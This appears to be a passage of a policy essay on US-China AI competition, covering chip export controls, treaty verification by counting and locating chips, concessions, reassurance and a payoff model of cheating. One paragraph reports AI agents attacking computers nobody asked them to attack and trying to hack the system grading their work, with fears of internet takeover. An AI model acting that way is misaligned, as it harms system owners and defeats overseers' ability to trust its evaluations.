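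The AI Overwatch Act's ban might be easier to end. If it runs for only 18 months, Congress will have to decide in 2028 whether to renew it, and evidence of a plateau could affect that decision. IANS's *US senators target China tech loopholes* (2026) describes another proposal, for a yearly government report comparing China's AI chips, computing capacity and models with America's, which would help with such a decision.

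### Would China stop making its own chips?

China would almost certainly keep its chip programme if AI progress levelled off. The programme began years before the controls on AI chips, and phones, cars and weapons would still need chips. But Beijing might cut spending on parts that mainly serve AI, such as high-bandwidth memory, especially if Chinese factories ended up making more than buyers wanted.

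Lifting the American controls probably wouldn't change this. In April 2018 Washington banned American companies from supplying ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, for breaking a settlement over sales to Iran and North Korea. ZTE all but shut down. Trump lifted the ban three months later in return for a $1 billion fine and new management, but the next year China's national chip fund raised about 50% more than it had in 2014. Even with the ban lifted, Beijing knew that Washington could close a large Chinese company within weeks.

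Hsu argues that once a Chinese chip is good enough, a reliable supply matters more to a company than somewhat better performance. During a plateau, more Chinese chips would be good enough, because the models they had to run would stop getting more demanding.

Beijing's complaints are also mostly about supply. When Congress moved in July 2026 to add the three chip measures to the defence bill, China's government called them a threat to global supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). A plateau in AI would not address that complaint, and it would give Huawei more time to catch up.

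## Could fear of near AGI lead to restraint instead?

If AI keeps improving quickly, the two governments may come to fear it more than each other. A government that expects AGI within three years and thinks its own labs might lose control of it has a strong reason to bargain, because a disaster in either country would hurt both. In the RAND model of the race as a prisoner's dilemma, the case for holding back also gets stronger as AGI gets closer, if the danger outweighs the prize.

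There is a Cold War precedent for this kind of restraint. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war, and within a year they had set up a hotline and signed a treaty against testing nuclear weapons in the air, in space or under water. But both governments had just lived through that danger, whereas no one has yet seen an AGI escape control.

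The closest thing so far to an incident that could frighten both governments happened at OpenAI, and Amodei described it in September 2026. A swarm of AI agents attacked computers that no one had asked them to attack, and tried to hack the system that was grading their work. Nobody was hurt and the damage was minimal, but Amodei worried that in 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet. A worse incident might frighten Washington and Beijing at once. Restraint depends on both being afraid, because Beijing has little reason to stop if only Washington is.

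Under a bargain, inspectors could count chips to check that both sides were keeping to a limit. The United States could also offer chips as a concession, or withhold them as insurance while it slowed down.

### Counting the chips

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) explain how the counting might work. Inspectors would visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none were removed. They would also monitor the few factories that make advanced chips. Scher and Thiergart prefer this to searching for secret data centres, because developers are learning to train one model across many sites.

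Newer chips might report their own location. A chip would reply to signals from servers around the world, and the delay would show the maximum distance between the chip and each server. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. The chip would identify itself with a secret key, and a government that extracted the key could fake the location.

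Inspectors also need to know what the chips are doing. An operator could keep a register of every job, and inspectors could rerun a sample of them in a data centre that both countries trusted. Or they could restrict the connections between groups of, say, 128 chips. Each group could still answer users' questions, because text takes up little data, but it couldn't exchange the huge volumes of data with other groups that a large training run needs.

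Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty along these lines in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that thinks superintelligence could cause human extinction. Their treaty would ban training runs of more than 10^24 operations and require approval for any above 10^22. It would forbid training the 100-billion-weight model described at the start, which takes 6 × 10^24 operations. The treaty would also ban clusters of more than 16 H100s outside monitored sites.

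Sixteen H100s would need about five years to reach the 10^24 limit. But if inspectors found 99 per cent of China's compute, they would miss the equivalent of 27,000 H100s, which could reach the limit in about 26 hours if engineers could link them. If inspectors missed 1 per cent of the big American cloud providers' 16 million H100 equivalents, those chips could reach it in less than five hours, so Beijing would have even more reason than Washington to worry about hidden chips. The hidden Chinese chips would need nearly three years for a run a thousand times larger, so how much the missed chips matter depends on how much compute dangerous AI needs.

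That amount will probably fall. If algorithms keep getting three times as efficient each year, in six years 10^24 operations will do what takes about 7 × 10^26 today. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict research on algorithms as well and check compliance partly through interviews and whistleblowers. This is the weakest part of the plan, because a researcher can test an idea on a few chips and keep quiet about it.

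Inspections could begin immediately, but Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that most other ways to verify a treaty needed years of development. People who expect AGI in two years have the most reason to want a treaty, but on their timeline there is little time to develop these tools. If both governments let foreign inspectors into their data centres, that access can partly make up for worse tools.

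Scher and Thiergart say export controls make chips easier to count because they concentrate compute in fewer countries. The controls may also make counting harder in the long run. TSMC and Nvidia can tell inspectors how many chips they have made, but if the controls push Chinese companies towards Huawei, more of China's chips will come from factories that only Beijing can open to inspectors.

### Slowing down while holding China back

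Amodei wants the United States to pursue coordination with China on safety while keeping its chip export controls as insurance. His September essay proposed that independent evaluators work inside AI companies, that companies in democracies agree on limits to the pace of progress, and that democratic governments then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. His November essay set out principles for American legislation, including a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one.

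Anthropic's CEO opposed a general pause in November, calling it "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. By early December he had said he would support one if it came with a verifiable global freeze that included China, according to Betz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*. That condition would be hard to meet, so his position may have changed less than it seems.

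The plan depends on how much time the American lead provides. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. Chinese models have recently been four to seven months behind, and Scher and colleagues think a pause by the United States alone would gain about six months. Strict chip controls might widen the lead to between seven and eleven months.

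A leader can delay its progress by the same total before losing its lead, whether it slows down or stops. Suppose it is seven months ahead and drops to half speed. The follower catches up after 14 months, and the leader has delayed its own progress by seven. The lead could allow a longer delay if Chinese labs depend heavily on copying American methods, as in Gan's example of a six-month lead that allowed a year's pause. Otherwise the United States can't gain a year or two without China's cooperation, even with strict controls. Two of Amodei's 90-day waits would use up six months, most or all of the current lead.

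Controls could also make that cooperation less likely. In his September essay, Amodei asked Washington not to sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China. Beijing called his slowdown plan a Cold War script (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). This reaction isn't surprising, because China would have to accept a slowdown that keeps the United States ahead.

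*The Race to What* (Bauschard, 2026) agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks how China would react if America gained the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants. The Toda Peace Institute argues that if the danger is as great as Amodei thinks, governance must extend beyond a coalition of democracies. It wants the United Nations to start work on verification before the next big advance in AI.

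### Would easing the controls build trust?

The opposite view is that Washington should loosen the controls because AGI may be close. If safety requires both countries to pause together, each new ban makes Chinese leaders more suspicious just when the United States needs them to agree. A larger lead could also make Americans less willing to sign a fair treaty, since they would have to give up more.

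People who hold this view doubt that China would accept permanent second place, since its government teaches that foreign powers humiliated the country for a century because it had fallen behind in technology. They also note that the first treaty limiting American and Soviet missiles, in 1972, came only after the Soviet Union had roughly caught up.

Rivals have also agreed to arms limits when one side was well ahead. The United States had several times as many nuclear warheads as the Soviet Union when they signed the 1963 test ban. In 1922 Japan accepted a treaty that allowed it three tons of battleships for every five that Britain and the United States were each allowed. In return, those two countries promised not to build new fortifications on many of their Pacific islands. A rival can therefore accept an unequal deal if it gets something for it, though Japan gave notice in 1934 that it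 would leave the treaty.

Washington could offer Beijing chips as its concession, but they would probably have to be better than the H200, which Beijing has been turning away. EUV machines would be worth far more to China, but they would help it build a chip industry that no longer needed American permission, so Washington could not easily take back the benefit.

Concessions in instalments would be safer than one large sale. Suppose China let inspectors into its data centres, and after each successful inspection the United States allowed the sale of 200,000 chips as powerful as the H200. By the lag formula, each instalment would bring China about 11 days closer to the United States. If China expelled the inspectors after the first instalment, the United States would have lost about 11 days of its lead and could stop the rest.

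Loosening the controls without getting a limit in return looks much riskier. It might build goodwill, but it would certainly give Chinese labs more compute, and they would keep the extra chips even if the goodwill faded. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, bringing two countries closer in compute can also make both more eager to race.

### Promising not to use AGI for conquest

The United States could also try to make its lead less frightening. *Demonstrating Restraint*, by Patell and Guest, is about how Washington might convince rivals that it would not threaten their survival even if AI gave it the power to do so. The aim is to make a preventive attack on the United States less likely. This approach doesn't require American labs to slow down.

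Beijing would fear such a threat only if it thought that AI could give one country decisive power, that the United States was on track to get it, and that Washington would use it to crush China. Suppose Beijing puts the chances of these at 50, 60 and 50 per cent, each assuming the ones before it are true. The chance of all three is then 15 per cent. If Beijing would consider attacking when that combined chance is above 12 per cent, Washington only has to lower the third figure from 50 to below 40 per cent. But if Beijing were already certain of the first two, Washington would have to lower the third to below 12 per cent, which would be far harder.

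Chip controls could undo some of this reassurance. Suppose American promises lower the last figure to 35 per cent, and so the total to 10.5 per cent. If tighter controls then raise the chance that the United States gets decisive power from 60 to 80 per cent, the total rises again to 14 per cent. These figures are invented, but whatever the true ones are, the further ahead Washington expects to be, the more convincing its promises have to be.

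Public promises alone may not convince anyone. An aggressive government could promise restraint and then break its word once it had overwhelming power, because the gain would far outweigh the damage to its reputation. A sincere government might also change its mind or lose an election. Washington approved H200 sales in December 2025 and closed off remote access less than a year later, so Beijing has reason to doubt that American AI policy will last.

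Patell and Guest therefore also consider "foreclosure guarantees", actions that would make it hard or impossible for the United States to crush a rival later. Some would need technology that doesn't exist yet, but more practical options include writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that specify how a model should behave. Such promises would have to cover companies too, because Chinese military researchers treated Google DeepMind's abilities as an extension of American state power after its AlphaGo system mastered Go.

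Mazarr, the RAND researcher who criticised the idea of keeping the peace through threats of sabotage, proposes instead that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. They could also cooperate against dangers that both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. The United States would meanwhile gather better intelligence on foreign AI, keep investing so that it didn't fall behind, and make its data centres and essential services hard to disable.

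The last part matters most, because a country that can survive an attack and retaliate is safer even if it can't trust its rival's promise. Mazarr's plan also doesn't require inspecting training runs. But it would do little to stop either country from losing control of its own AI, since both would keep building at full speed. The plan is better suited to superintelligence arriving gradually, as Mazarr expects, than to one lab suddenly getting far ahead.

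### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

Trump and Xi met in Washington on September 24, 2026, and created a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. In its account of the meeting, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the White House promised another exchange by November. The Chinese government confirmed the dialogue and the channel, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House said the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese text still used the term AI.

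The channel could be useful if, for example, a failed training run looked like sabotage. But Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the two governments haven't said which incidents they would report or what they would tell each other. If a Chinese lab's AI agents attacked an American hospital without being told to, Beijing might call Washington, or it might treat the attack as a private company's problem.

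The leaders met again in Shenzhen on November 19, three days after Washington announced the remote-access rule. They agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi wanted AI to stay under human control, as Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported.

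The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This goes further than a 2024 understanding between Biden and Xi, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons. But *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how the agreement would work. "Involved" could mean that an officer studies every target, or that an officer starts the software once and it chooses a thousand targets.

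Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved. China's commerce ministry had threatened countermeasures over the new rule, yet the Chinese account of the meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI (China Money Network, *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties*, 2026). Tighter controls didn't stop the talks, which is some evidence for Amodei's view that Washington can pursue both controls and talks, but it is weak because neither country has yet had to give anything up in the talks.

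The dialogue could still lay the groundwork for an agreement that is harder to reach. IFP, an American think tank, recommends using it to draft joint guidelines for managing rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare verification methods. IFP cites a July letter in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies urged Washington to work with other countries on ways to control the speed of automated AI research. Engineers from both countries could start by testing location checks on a few hundred chips, without committing either government to a limit.

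### The temptation to cheat

Suppose the two countries did agree to hold back. The payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma described earlier show when one of them would cheat. Winning is worth 100, and holding back together is worth 60 to each. If one country finishes a secret project, it wins and gets 100 − c, where c is the loss from the added danger. If inspectors find the project first, the agreement collapses and both countries race, for 60 − c each. With a chance p of finishing unseen, cheating pays when

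p(100 − c) + (1 − p)(60 − c) > 60, which is the same as p > c/40

If inspectors have a 10 per cent chance of finding the project each month, a project that needs m months stays hidden with probability 0.9^m. Cheating therefore pays only if the project is short enough:

| Loss from the added danger | Chance of staying hidden needed | Longest project worth hiding, if inspectors have a 10% chance each month | Longest project worth hiding, if they have a 30% chance |
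|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25% | 13 months | 4 months |
| 20 | 50% | 7 months | 2 months |
| 30 | 75% | 3 months | Less than 1 month |
| 40 or more | 100% | None | None |

If the danger counts as a loss of 10 and the inspections are weak, the agreement holds while AGI is two years of secret work away, but one of the countries will be tempted to cheat once AGI is a year away. Expecting AGI soon therefore favors restraint only if both governments are very afraid of it or the inspections are very good. The example leaves out sanctions and other punishments, which would make cheating less tempting. It also leaves out suspicion, which makes cheating more tempting because a country that thinks its rival is already cheating will expect to lose if it keeps its word.

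Both governments would therefore do best to sign a treaty while AGI still seems some way off, but they also have the least reason to sign one then. Neither seems frightened enough to do so now. Trump is wary of regulation, most evidence suggests that Beijing doesn't expect AGI soon, and Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for their treaty doesn't exist.

Arms control shows how much inspections matter. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed a convention that banned biological weapons but provided for no routine inspections, and it then ran a huge secret biological weapons programme for most of the next two decades. In 1987 it signed a treaty with the United States to destroy a whole class of nuclear missiles, and each country stationed inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories. A chip treaty would need similar inspections at the factories that make Huawei's chips, so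 Beijing would have to admit foreign inspectors to an industry it is building to escape foreign control.
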